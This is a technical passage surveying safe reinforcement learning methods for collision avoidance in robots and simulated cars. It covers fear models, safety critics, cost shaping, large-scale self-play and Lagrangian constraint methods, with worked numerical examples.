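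When critical events are rare, ordinary driving adds a second kind of noise. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles*, divided training data into rare, safety-critical events and normal events. In their model, normal events contribute nothing to the gradient on average, but each one still adds random noise. An estimate that uses all the data and one that sets the contribution of normal events to zero are both correct on average, but the variance of the first is at least 1/ρ times that of the second, where ρ is the proportion of critical events. If one sample in a million is critical, using all the data multiplies the variance by at least a million.

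This result assumes that the squared size of a sample's contribution is unrelated to whether the event is critical, which is false when the collision penalty is very large. At the fork, collisions account for about 192 of the 196 units of variance, so ignoring safe trips would remove almost none of the variance. Discarding ordinary data therefore helps most when penalties are moderate.

Liu and Feng also warn against training on crashes alone. The critical set has to include near misses, in which the car did something that prevented a crash. Otherwise, the agent sees what to avoid but not what works. Many steps of a crash recording don't belong in the set, because nothing dangerous had happened yet.

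### Why agents forget collisions

Suppose the robot has learned from its collisions and switched to the long route. If it stores its estimates in a table, with a separate entry for each state and action, the estimate for the short route doesn't change. But if it uses a neural network, the same parameters produce the estimates for both routes, so each update from a long trip can also shift the estimate for the short one, and there are no new collisions to correct it. If that estimate drifts from 7 to above 8, the robot returns to the short route, and it will make 50 trips on average before it collides again.

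Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this problem with the deep Q-network (DQN) in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. A DQN learns a value for each action in each state by replaying steps from a memory of past experience. Once new, safe steps have displaced the old crashes from that memory, the policy can drift back towards crashing. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because the memory no longer contains the crashes it applied to. An unlimited memory only postpones the problem, since crashes become an ever smaller share of what the network replays.

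Their test problem, Adventure Seeker, is a very simple control problem. A player stands on a slope, at a position between 0 and 1, and moves left or right by 0.01 plus random noise. The reward at each step equals the player's height, and falling off either end is a catastrophe that ends the episode. A good policy climbs to a safe height and turns back whenever it goes above that height. The DQN soon learned such a policy, but with further training it began always moving right, which took it towards higher rewards and then over the edge.

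The remedy, intrinsic fear, keeps a separate memory that never discards danger. Whenever a catastrophe happens, the algorithm stores the last k states before it in a danger memory and the earlier states of the episode in a safe memory. A second network, the fear model, trains on equal numbers from each and estimates the probability, F, that a state is within k steps of a catastrophe. The DQN's target becomes

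r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

where Q is the DQN's value for an action and λ is a fixed weight, here 40 for Adventure Seeker. In effect, the algorithm converts a sparse event into a learned penalty at every dangerous step.

All the agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling off the slope within 14 episodes. The choice of radius k mattered in Cart-Pole, a standard task in which a cart must keep a pole upright. With a radius of 5 steps, some agents survived for millions of steps and others kept failing. In the failing runs, the fear model gave a warning only during the last 5 moves, when it was too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues therefore widened the radius to 20, which helped by extending the warning back to states where the agent could still act on it. Replaying catastrophes more often without a fear model did no better than the ordinary DQN.

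The results on Atari games were less consistent. In Asteroids, the agents with intrinsic fear scored higher and died less often. In Seaquest, they scored higher but died about as often as before, possibly because the extra points were worth the lost lives. Any penalty with a fixed weight, whether supplied by a designer or a network, allows that trade.

### Critics that predict failure

A designer can also keep the fear model's prediction out of the reward and use it to veto actions. A safety critic estimates the probability that an action will eventually lead to failure. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained one with the same backward rule as an ordinary critic. Its target is 1 if the current state is a failure, and otherwise

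γ_safe × Q_safe(s′, a′),

where Q_safe is the critic's own estimate for the next state and action, and γ_safe is a separate discount factor. The estimates stay between 0 and 1, however serious the failure is. At each step, the algorithm samples actions from the policy and discards those whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, ε. If none passes, it takes the least risky one.

A safety critic changes where the collisions can happen, but it does not reduce the number the agent needs. At the fork, a standard error of 1 in a return that includes a penalty of 100 corresponds to an error of one percentage point in the collision probability, and estimating the probability that precisely also takes about 200 trips. Because the critic's estimates don't depend on the reward, Srinivasan and colleagues could train it on an easier task, in a setting that tolerates failures, and then use it to protect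 the agent while it learned a harder task.

A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then to run at 0.4. While learning to run, it fell about 5% of the time with the safety critic and about three times as often when trained by the same algorithm without it. When a robotic hand had to rotate a cube, the agent with the safety critic had the fewest drops, but the agent without it performed the task better.

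In another of their tests, which closely resembles the fork, an agent with unsteady movements could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer way round. It crossed the bridge with ε at 0.2 and went round with ε at 0.05. A threshold of 0.05 would still allow the fork's short route, which has a 2% risk. The designer of a safety critic has to choose an acceptable probability of failure instead of a penalty.

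Srinivasan and colleagues also proved that every policy during the second stage of training stays within the threshold, but they assumed that any action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above ε, which excludes rare accidents. A forklift that hits the robot 2% of the time would break this assumption at ε = 0.05. The proof also requires the safety critic to be exact and its training data to cover every situation the agent will meet later.

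An inexact critic is most dangerous when it underestimates the risk of an action that the agent has never tried. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) therefore trains its critic to overestimate risk. An extra training term raises the estimated risk of actions that the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the recorded data. The critic then rates unfamiliar actions as dangerous until the agent collects evidence that they are safe. The agent rejects actions whose estimated risk is above a threshold, which falls as the failure rate in the last round rises. If the designer allows failure in 10% of episodes and the last round had 4%, the threshold at γ = 0.99 is (1 − 0.99) × (0.10 − 0.04), or 0.0006.

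In five simulated robot domains, this method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods for safe exploration. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the failure probability after each update. Unless updates are very small, the bound can exceed 1, in which case it guarantees nothing, because one of its terms contains the factor γ/(1 − γ)², which is 9,900 at γ = 0.99. The researchers acknowledge that an agent whose only signal is failure has to fail a few times to learn anything.

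### Which steps were to blame?

Sometimes nobody can point to the moment of failure. A person who watches a recording of a robot may judge the whole trip unsafe without being able to give a number for each step. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, developed a method, TraCeS, that learns step-by-step blame from such verdicts. It writes the probability that a trip is safe as a product of one factor per step:

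P(safe) = p₀ × p₁ × p₂ × …

Each factor lies between 0 and 1. A factor of 1 means the step added no danger, and a low factor means the trip became much less likely to count as safe. For example, if each of the fork's five steps near the hazard had a factor of 0.98 and all other steps had 1, the trip would have a probability of about 0.90 of being safe. A network learns the factors by predicting the labels. It keeps a summary of the trip so far, because the same step can be harmless early in the trip but decisive later.

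Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which an algorithm can treat as a cumulative cost. TraCeS requires the expected sum of the logarithms to be at least log 0.9. If discounting is ignored, this is slightly stricter than requiring an average safety probability of 0.9.

Low and Kumar tested TraCeS on 12 simulated control tasks. A script labelled a trip unsafe once its total cost exceeded 25, a rule the agent was not given. TraCeS kept the average cost below 25 on all 12 tasks. In one task with a simulated car, it reached a reward of 17.4 and a cost of 11.3 with about 4,000 labelled trips. RLSF, an earlier method that also learned from labels but was given the limit, reached a reward of 14.3 and a cost of 33.8 with about 7,500. A standard constrained algorithm with access to the true costs reached a reward of 18.3. TraCeS fell further behind that algorithm in a running task called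 HalfCheetah, where its reward was about 21% lower.

Most of the blame fell on the costs that pushed the total over the limit of 25, and it peaked in the five steps just after the crossing, although earlier costs had contributed as much to the total. Stretches without any cost received little blame. This is a reasonable way to interpret labels that change only when the total crosses the limit, but it gives the agent less warning than an equal penalty for every step that incurs a cost.

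TraCeS also benefited from an existing dataset, on which Low and Kumar first trained its safety model until it was about 95% accurate. If only one trip in 10,000 were unsafe, a model that labelled every trip safe would be 99.99% accurate but would miss every unsafe trip. Identifying which steps made a trip unsafe does not provide more unsafe trips to learn from.

### Enough simulated driving to make collisions common

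The most direct way to deal with rare collisions is to simulate so much driving that they happen often. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple built a simulator called Gigaflow that runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. One neural network controls every road user and learns through self-play, meaning that the agent trains against copies of itself, so the traffic becomes more skilful as the agent does. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres in under 10 days on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

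The collision penalty is an ordinary term in the reward. Its weight varies randomly between road users, so some drive cautiously and others aggressively. The simulator also makes danger more common by having up to 5% of road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10% sometimes brake hard for no reason. After 100 million steps of experience, the cars still drove out of their lanes and crashed. After 100 billion steps, they could reliably merge from several lanes into one.

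Most of this experience is uneventful, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues discard it. For each step they estimate the advantage, which is how much better or worse the chosen action was than the critic's estimate. They drop every step whose advantage is below 1% of a running estimate of the largest, which removes about 80% of the data and makes training 2.3 times as fast. This is close to what Liu and Feng recommend, and it doesn't require defining a critical event in advance. A near miss stays in the data if its outcome differed enough from the critic's estimate.

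In a long simulated test, the trained cars drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. The paper gives a figure of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States. The two figures aren't equivalent, because every road user in the test was a copy of the same policy, with its settings adjusted to favour safety. The policy also outperformed specialised systems on three outside benchmarks. On one of these, with 44,097 short scenarios based on real traffic, it had 187 collisions, and its developers judged only five to be both avoidable and its fault.

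Simulation on this scale provides more data instead of reducing the amount that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated an agent needs. Even a car that had an incident only every 3 million kilometres would have about 530 in 1.6 billion kilometres, which is plenty to learn from. But the merging manoeuvre in their experiment takes about 400 metres, so the same distance is equivalent to 4 billion manoeuvres. At their target of one accident in a billion, the whole training run would contain only about four accidents.

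When real mistakes become this rare, errors in the simulator can outnumber them. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that as the policy improved, bugs came to cause most of the recorded collisions and off-road events. Some cars were recorded as leaving the road because the map had gaps less than a millimetre wide between neighbouring lanes. The team had to watch recordings of incidents and remove the false ones, or the agent would have learned to avoid dangers that did not exist.

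Sisask tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach with a different simulator, but the resulting models did not match Gigaflow's performance. Gigaflow gives its agents exact lists of nearby objects, not camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends large-scale self-play to images, but at that stage it replaces reinforcement learning with a form of imitation because imitation needs less data.

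A further problem is that all the simulated collisions are with copies of the agent. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) points out that pure self-play can produce driving conventions that work well among the agents but are incompatible with people. If every car in the simulator expects others to squeeze through a gap at the last moment, doing so causes few collisions, and the critic learns to predict little penalty for it. The manoeuvre would then look safe after 1.6 billion kilometres of practice but be dangerous around a human driver who brakes instead.

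## What should a per-step cost count?

A per-step cost can register danger before a collision, so an agent can learn from ordinary trips instead of waiting for crashes. How much this helps depends on what the designer counts. A cost that starts at the obstacle's surface gives no warning, while starting it far away gives ample warning but also applies the cost to safe behaviour, and the agent may accept a lower return to avoid it.

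### Zones and distances

The simplest cost is an indicator, which is 1 when a condition holds and 0 otherwise. For a hazard zone Z and an agent at position x,

c = 1 if x is in Z, and 0 otherwise.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) uses this indicator cost in a simulated maze, where each step inside a marked cell costs 1 and the budget is 5. The cost is 0 right up to the edge of a cell and the same everywhere inside it. Only the critic can predict the cost before the agent enters a cell, and it can learn to do so only after the agent has entered such cells often enough. The cost is also the same for every visit, so each short trip at the fork adds 5 even if the loading bay is empty.

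A distance indicator sets the cost to 1 whenever the gap to an obstacle is smaller than a set distance, so the penalized zone moves with the obstacle. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses this cost when a robot comes too close to obstacles and, in another task, assigns a cost for leaving a safe region. The distance cost starts before contact but does not depend on speed, so the car in Angulo and colleagues' work can incur less cost by driving straight at a wall than by driving alongside it.

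### Closing speed

One way to include speed is to use time headway, the distance to another vehicle divided by the agent's own speed. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) assigns a cost when a car's headway falls below a threshold. With a one-second threshold, the cost would start at 10 metres for a car travelling at 10 metres per second and at 30 metres for one travelling at 30. A car following another closely at the same speed would also incur the cost, even though the gap isn't shrinking.

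Time-to-collision divides the distance by the closing speed instead. Teng, Li and Huang (2026), in *CARGO*, trained simulated cars to merge onto a motorway. Along with a collision indicator, they used a cost for the nearest vehicle ahead and the nearest one behind. Leaving out weights and small constants, it is

c = 1 / min(TTC, T_max) while the two vehicles approach each other, and 0 otherwise.

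If the per-step cost is the inverse of time-to-collision, two cars that are 20 metres apart and closing at 10 metres per second have a cost of 0.5, because they would collide in 2 seconds. At the same closing speed, the cost rises to 2 when they are 5 metres apart.

Less obviously, the formula also penalises harmless behaviour. Because it caps the time-to-collision at T_max, any approach incurs a cost of at least 1/T_max. If the cap were 10 seconds, a car gaining on another at walking pace from 100 metres away would incur a cost of 0.1 at every step. A car also incurs a cost when another approaches it from behind. But a car following 2 metres behind another at the same speed incurs no cost.

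The dense cost in *BAP-SRL* avoids charging slow, distant approaches. It is zero when the time-to-collision exceeds 1.5 seconds, and otherwise proportional to

(1 − TTC/1.5)² × H,

where H is the estimated harm. The first factor is 0.25 at 0.75 seconds and 0.64 at 0.3 seconds. But H is the change in the car's own velocity in a collision. If two cars of equal mass collide at 10 metres per second, H is 5. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kilograms with the bicycle, H is about 0.6, although the cyclist is far more likely to die. The planner partly offsets this by giving the cyclist's costs a higher priority during training.

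### Charging for every approach

He, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *AutoCost*, asked why constrained algorithms still break safety rules when the cost limit is zero. They trained robots to reach goals among hazards in Safety Gym with two such algorithms, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian. The average cost fell to 0.5 when that was the limit, but neither algorithm reached zero cost when the limit was zero. A limit of −1 brought CPO to zero violations but greatly reduced its return, and negative limits made no difference to PPO-Lagrangian.

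He and colleagues argued that indicator costs share the weakness of sparse rewards because the agent gets no signal until it breaks the rule. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) later showed this effect in a critic, using recordings of simulated highway driving. Each unsafe episode stopped at the first unsafe moment, with a single cost of 1 at that step. The critic's estimates were near zero everywhere else, even where the car was already dangerously close to others.

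To fix this, they spread that single cost over the episode. After each step, a second network predicts the episode's total cost, and the change in its prediction becomes the cost of that step. If the prediction rises from 0.2 to 0.7 as the car pulls out, that step's cost is 0.5. A correction at the last step makes the costs add up to the original total, so in theory exactly the same policies satisfy the limit. This holds for undiscounted totals, because discounting gives more weight to a cost that moves to an earlier step. Violations fell roughly fivefold on the highway and in a robot-arm task, without a significant loss of return. Gelo and colleagues caution that the network learns which situations tend to precede violations, not which actions cause them.

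He and colleagues first tried a dense cost designed by hand:

c = max(d(previous) − d(now), 0),

where d is the distance to the nearest hazard. Any step towards a hazard has a cost, from any distance. A robot that passes a hazard safely, starting 3 metres away and coming no closer than half a metre, incurs 2.5. CPO quickly reached zero violations with this cost, but its return suffered. PPO-Lagrangian ended near zero violations with a satisfactory return. He and colleagues attribute the difference to the design of the algorithms. A likely explanation is that almost any path to a goal breaks a limit of zero under this cost, and CPO attends only to the constraint while the limit is broken.

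Two variants did worse. The first removed the maximum, which made the cost negative whenever the robot moved away from a hazard, so a total of zero no longer meant that the robot had broken no rule. Neither algorithm eliminated violations with this version. The second assigned a cost of 1 to every step on which the distance did not increase, including steps when the robot stood still, and returns fell sharply.

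A per-step cost can fall when the agent moves away from a violation without cancelling the cost of the violation itself. *Formal Language Constraints for Markov Decision Processes* (2019) keeps the original cost, adds to it when the agent approaches a violation, and subtracts from it when the agent backs away. These adjustments become small when the next violation is far off.

He and colleagues then searched for a cost function automatically. Each candidate was a neural network with 41 parameters that computed an extra cost from the robot's distance readings for hazards. They started with 50 random candidates and trained a CPO agent and a PPO-Lagrangian agent with each. They kept the 10% whose agents committed the fewest violations. Once enough candidates had reached zero violations, they instead kept those with the highest return. They then randomly changed the parameters of the candidates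 they kept to produce the next generation. The search took about 54 hours on two graphics cards.

With the best candidate for the extra cost, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO both reached zero violations in the environment used for the search and in three others with a different task, a different type of obstacle or both. Returns were lower than without the extra cost. Both algorithms also reached zero violations with a wheeled robot. With a four-legged robot, only PPO-Lagrangian did, because CPO failed to learn the task.

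The discovered function creates a safety margin by assigning a cost when the robot is close to a hazard but still outside it. A hand-tuned margin also produced zero violations, but with a much lower return.

The combined cost stayed above its limit of zero even after actual violations had fallen to zero. No policy could have met the limit, because the network's output passes through a function that is always positive. The extra cost constantly pushed the policy away from hazards, and the limit no longer represented a level of danger that anyone had chosen to accept.

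### A buffer around the obstacle

Hao tested a margin more directly. The study borrows the artificial potential field from classical robot planning, in which obstacles repel the robot. For a gap of d centimetres between the tip of the robot arm and a pillar's surface, the potential is

Φ = ((8 − d)/8)² when d is between 0 and 8,

with a value of 1 inside the pillar and 0 beyond 8 centimetres. At its weight of 1.5, it subtracts 1.5 per step at the surface, about 0.38 at 4 centimetres and about 0.09 at 6.

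At every step, the rest of the reward subtracts the distance to the goal and a fixed 0.05, and another 0.2 if the arm is inside a pillar. It adds 5 for reaching the goal and a smaller amount for progress, and it has minor penalties for uneven speed and for rising above the pillars. Without the potential, the reward doesn't depend on the gap between the arm and the pillar as long as the arm stays outside, so the shortest collision-free path, which skims the pillar's surface, has the highest return.

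A path like that fails if the pillar is wider than expected. Hao trained policies with pillars 3 centimetres in radius and tested them with radii of up to 5.5 centimetres, which the arm could not observe. The table shows the average gap at the training radius and how often the arm reached its goal without a collision. The versions without the potential also lack the height penalty, but this omission made no difference to the result.

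| Reward | Smallest gap | Success at 3 cm | Success at 4 cm | Success at 5.5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the potential | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |
| Without it, collision penalty 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Without it, collision penalty 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| Without it, collision penalty 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |

The potential made no significant difference to success at the training radius, but it helped when the pillars were larger than in training. Raising the collision penalty to 25 times its original size did not narrow this gap, and raising it to 50 times helped in only a few training runs. Hao did not test larger penalties, so one might still work. The potential also eliminated collisions sooner, after a median of 15,000 training steps compared with about 127,500 without it.

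The arm can't observe the pillar's radius, so it follows the same path whatever the pillar's size, and the average gap shrinks to 22.9 millimetres at a radius of 5.5 centimetres.

Hao let episodes continue after a collision because the policy without the potential had failed to learn when collisions ended the episode, which would have left no safety margins to compare. But this choice keeps the penalty for a collision small. The arm moves up to 5 centimetres per step, so it can cross a 6-centimetre pillar in a step or two, for a penalty of 0.2 to 0.4. As Hao acknowledges, this small penalty probably explains some of the failures with wider pillars.

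The potential also penalizes the arm for passing close to a pillar, even when it passes safely. Paths were about 19% longer with the potential, and the arm failed to reach 5.7% of its goals at the training radius, mostly those at the far edge of the goal area. Doubling the potential's weight widened the gap to 68 millimetres but stopped 3 of 10 policies from learning to reach the goal. Halving it left a gap of 25 millimetres and a collision rate of about 43% with the widest pillars. Hao kept the potential in the reward at a fixed weight, and nobody has tested whether the same formula, used as a cost under a limit, produces a similar margin.

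### Can the agent still avoid a collision?

A buffer of fixed width is too narrow at high speed and too wide at low speed. On a slippery road with a friction coefficient of 0.3, a car needs about 17 metres to stop from 10 metres per second and about 38 metres to stop from 15 metres per second. At 25 metres from an obstacle, the slower car can stop in time, but the faster one has to steer round it.

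*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* bases its cost on whether the car can still avoid danger. It defines a function h(x) that is positive if the car overlaps an obstacle or has become unstable, and negative otherwise. V(x) is the highest value of h that the car will reach from state x if it responds as well as possible to the worst disturbances. The states where V is zero or less, from which the car can still stay safe, form the motion safety set, a finite-time analogue of the invariance kernel.

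Computing V exactly is impractical for a realistic car, so the researchers estimated it from more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres by five professional drivers. A network learned V much as a critic learns future cost, except that it carries the worst future value of h backwards instead of a sum. The cost is

c = V/ε, clipped to lie between 0 and 1,

where ε sets how quickly the cost rises once the car leaves the safety set. The limit on the discounted total is 1.0.

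In simulation, the researchers compared this cost with one based on h alone, which measures only the present state. They ran each version ten times, and the car never hit the obstacle. With V, the car always returned to its lane and reached the target beyond the obstacle, but with h alone it did so in only 70% of runs. In the others, it left the road, turned too far or otherwise failed to recover after avoiding the obstacle.

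The trained policy was also tested on a real car on a slippery surface at about 15 metres per second. With the policy, the car's peak sideways speed was 0.67 metres per second and its peak steering angle was 5.0 degrees, compared with 1.24 metres per second and 11.3 degrees with a conventional planner and controller. This is one comparison with a different kind of controller, so it gives little evidence of how much the cost itself contributed.

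The main advantage of this cost over a distance indicator is that it doesn't penalize slow driving near an obstacle. It can still penalize harmless states because it assumes the worst disturbances, which may not happen. It also assumes the best possible response, so an agent that drives less well may incur no cost until after it can no longer recover with its own driving skill.

Learning V requires examples of danger, and about 35% of the trajectories in the drivers' dataset were collisions. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where recordings contain few violations or none. A language model turns a written safety rule into a deliberately cautious cost function, which also marks states near unsafe ones as unsafe. A learned model of the robot's movements then simulates what happens next to find states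 that are safe now but lead to a violation within a few steps. Xue and colleagues check that the function flags every known unsafe example, and that the share of safe examples it flags lies within a chosen range. If the function fails either check, the language model tries again. The second check would be useful for any of the costs above, since it measures how much harmless behaviour a cost counts as unsafe.

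The next table compares the costs for a robot near a wall in three cases, with 0.1-second steps. In the first, the robot drives along the wall, 0.2 metres away. In the second, it heads for the wall at 2 metres per second from 1 metre away, but it needs 1.3 metres to stop and has no room to turn. In the third, it rolls towards the wall at 0.1 metres per second from 3 metres away.

| Cost per step | Along the wall | Unable to stop | Slow approach |
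|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.3 m | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/TTC, capped at 10 s | 0 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Reduction in distance, in metres | 0 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Potential field, 0.3 m wide | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| Reachability | 0 | above 0, up to 1 | 0 |

The distance indicator and the potential field assign a cost only to the robot in no immediate danger. They would assign one to the second robot only after it could no longer stop in time.

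### From steps to seconds

A cumulative cost of 5 can describe very different behaviour. Suppose one policy clips the edge of a hazard zone five times, for one step each, and another enters once and stays near the centre for five steps. With an indicator cost and no discounting, both incur the same cost. A cost that grows with depth would distinguish them. For hazards, He and colleagues give the cost as max(0, R − d), where R is the hazard's radius and d is the distance from its centre. Five steps 1 centimetre inside the edge then cost 0.05, and five steps half a metre inside cost 2.5. But the limit is now in metres multiplied by steps, which is harder to relate to what a designer would want to allow.

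Indicator costs are easier to interpret, as long as the designer remembers that they count steps, not seconds. If each step at the fork lasts 0.2 seconds, the robot spends 1 second near the hazard and incurs a cost of 5. If the simulator runs at 20 steps per second, the same trip incurs a cost of 20, so a limit of 5 would allow only a quarter as much time near the hazard. The discount factor would also need to change, from 0.99 per step at the slower rate to about 0.9975 at the faster one.

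To set a limit, the designer can start with an acceptable exposure time and divide it by the step length:

d = acceptable exposure time / step length.

If the agent is allowed half a second of exposure per trip, the limit is 2.5 steps when each step lasts 0.2 seconds, or 10 steps when each lasts 0.05 seconds. A designer who knows the collision risk can use it to set the limit instead. The short route's 2% risk over 5 steps is about 0.4% per step, so accepting a 0.5% risk per trip gives a limit of about 1.25 steps, or a quarter of a second with 0.2-second steps.

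Another option is to limit the fraction of time spent in danger. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* divides each agent's total cost by the number of steps in the episode, so halving the step length leaves the result roughly unchanged. The total counts each neighbour separately, so an agent too close to two neighbours incurs twice the cost of being too close to one. If episodes vary in length, an agent could lower its average cost by waiting somewhere safe.

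Discounting complicates the conversion, because a limit on a discounted total no longer corresponds to a fixed number of steps. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) converts a budget B for an episode of H steps by spreading it evenly:

d = (B/H) × (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ).

For a budget of 5 over 200 steps with γ = 0.99, the discounted limit is about 2.2. This limit is right only if the danger is spread evenly. Five dangerous steps at the start have a discounted cost of 4.9 and break the limit, whereas about 15 at the end would satisfy it. The method therefore recalculates the limit after each step from the remaining budget and time. If the agent has used 3 of its 5 units by the halfway point, the new limit is about 1.3.

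The size of each cost matters as much as the limit. *BAP-SRL* assigns a cost of 50 to a collision and sets a limit of 0.1 for each of three road users. Without discounting, that allows one collision with each road user per 500 episodes, or collisions in 0.6% of episodes in total. The trained planner collided in 9% of test episodes, about 15 times the rate those limits allow.

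## How does an adjustable price keep cumulative cost under a limit?

The most common way to train a policy that stays within a cost limit is to put a price on cost. The algorithm subtracts λ points of return for every unit of cost, raises λ while the agent exceeds the limit, and lowers it while the agent stays below. Bista describes λ, the Lagrange multiplier, as a learned price of violating the constraint. Because λ changes only after the cost has changed, an agent can exceed the limit many times during training and still end within it.

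### From a limit to a price

The constrained problem asks for the highest return J(π) among policies whose cumulative cost J_C(π) is at most d. The Lagrangian combines the two in one number:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

An opponent who sees the policy and then picks λ to minimize L can lower L without bound by raising λ whenever the policy exceeds the limit. If the policy respects the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to J(π). The policy that does best against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem.

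Training algorithms reverse the order. For a given λ, ordinary reinforcement learning can search for the policy with the highest L. That highest value, g(λ), is never lower than the best return available within the limit, so the algorithm searches for the λ that minimizes g(λ).

At the fork, let the cost be the number of steps near the hazard, which is 5 on the short route and 0 on the long one, and let the limit be 1 per trip. Then

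g(λ) = max(10 − 5λ, 8) + λ.

The two routes tie at λ = 0.4. As λ increases, g falls by 4 per unit up to that price, while the short route is better, and then rises by 1 per unit once the long route is better. The minimum of g is 8.4, which is what the robot would earn on average by taking the short route on one trip in five, at an average cost of 1. Raising the limit from 1 to 2 would let the robot take the short route on two trips in five and earn 8.8, a gain of 0.4, which equals the price.

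The slope of g is d − J_C(π), where π is the best policy at the current price. Moving downhill therefore gives two alternating updates:

1. Improve the policy at the current λ, by raising J(π) − λJ_C(π).
2. Set λ to max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d)), where α is a step size.

### The cycle at the fork

Suppose α is 0.05, λ starts at 0.11, and the robot adapts fully to each new value of λ before its next trip. The cost of a short trip is 4 above the limit, which raises λ by 0.2. The cost of a long trip is 1 below the limit, which lowers λ by 0.05.

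| Trip | λ | Route | Cost | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | Short | 5 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.31 | Short | 5 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.51 | Long | 0 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.46 | Long | 0 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.41 | Long | 0 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.36 | Short | 5 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 0.56 | Long | 0 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.51 | Long | 0 | 0.46 |
| 9 | 0.46 | Long | 0 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.41 | Long | 0 | 0.36 |

From trip 6 onwards, the robot repeats a cycle of one short trip and four long ones. The average cost over the cycle is 1 and the average return is 8.4, so the cycle as a whole solves the constrained problem. But the short trip has a cost of 5, which is five times the limit, and each long trip has a cost of 0. A designer who stops training and installs the latest policy has a one-in-five chance of getting the policy that exceeds the limit.

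The average cost is higher at the start than in the later cycle. λ begins too low, so the first two trips are short, and the average cost over the first ten trips is 1.5. A smaller α would keep λ closer to 0.4 later on but prolong this initial overshoot. With α at 0.005, the robot would make 15 short trips before its first long one. It would then settle into the same ratio of one short trip to four long ones, because only that ratio makes the average cost equal the limit.

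### A multiplier inside PPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a widely used training algorithm that collects a batch of experience, improves the policy on it several times, and limits how far one batch can shift the probability of any action. PPO-Lagrangian adds a price and a second critic. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, set out a version that repeats these steps:

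1. Run the current policy and record reward and cost separately.
2. Estimate the average cost per episode and update λ.
3. Use the two critics to estimate each action's advantage over the policy's average, A_R for reward and A_C for cost.
4. Combine them into (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ).
5. Apply PPO's update, which makes actions with a positive combined advantage more likely and the others less likely.
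6. Train each critic on its own signal.

Suppose the robot currently takes each route half the time. The reward critic's estimate at the fork is 9 and the cost critic's is 2.5. Taking the short route then has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 2.5. At λ = 0.36, the difference A_R − λA_C is 0.1, so training makes the short route more likely. At λ = 0.56, the difference is −0.4, so training makes the short route less likely.

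Neither critic's estimates had to change when the price λ changed. If a single critic were trained on reward minus λ times cost, its estimate for the short route would have to move from 8.2 to 7.2, and until it did, actions would be evaluated at the old price. Stooke and colleagues therefore keep separate critics for reward and cost. They also divide the updates by 1 + λ, because a high price would otherwise make them very large and destabilise training.

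The designer no longer chooses the price, λ, but still has to set its starting value and step size. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation for a safe reinforcement learning library, starts λ at 0.001, so the agent has almost no reason to avoid cost at first. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, from a similar library, warns that results are sensitive to both settings. If either is too large, the return may fall, and if they are too small, the agent may exceed the limit.

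### Learning the size of a crash penalty

The adjustable price can also be a one-off penalty, λ, for a single event such as a crash. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) trains a simulated Mars rover to cross a grid on which shorter paths pass more rocks. Every step gives a reward of −0.01, and the rover moves in a random direction about 5% of the time. Crashing into a rock ends the episode with a reward of −λ. The designer sets an acceptable probability of crashing, 1% in one experiment and 50% in another, and the algorithm finds the value of λ that produces it.

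If collisions at the fork were limited to 0.4% per trip, this method would keep λ close to 100, the threshold for a fixed penalty, and the robot would again take the short route on one trip in five.

The algorithm, reward-constrained policy optimisation (RCPO), uses a single critic trained on reward minus λ times cost. This works because the critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest, so λ barely changes while the critic adjusts. The critic must be trained on a penalty that can be summed step by step with discounting, but the designer may want to limit something else, such as the probability of a crash. RCPO therefore trains the critic on the discounted penalty and updates λ from the quantity the designer limits.

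Tessler and colleagues proved that the process converges to a policy within the limit if the step sizes shrink suitably and every local minimum of the discounted penalty also satisfies the limit. This guarantee applies only to the end of training. Stooke and colleagues point out that, because the multiplier has to change more slowly than the policy, many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

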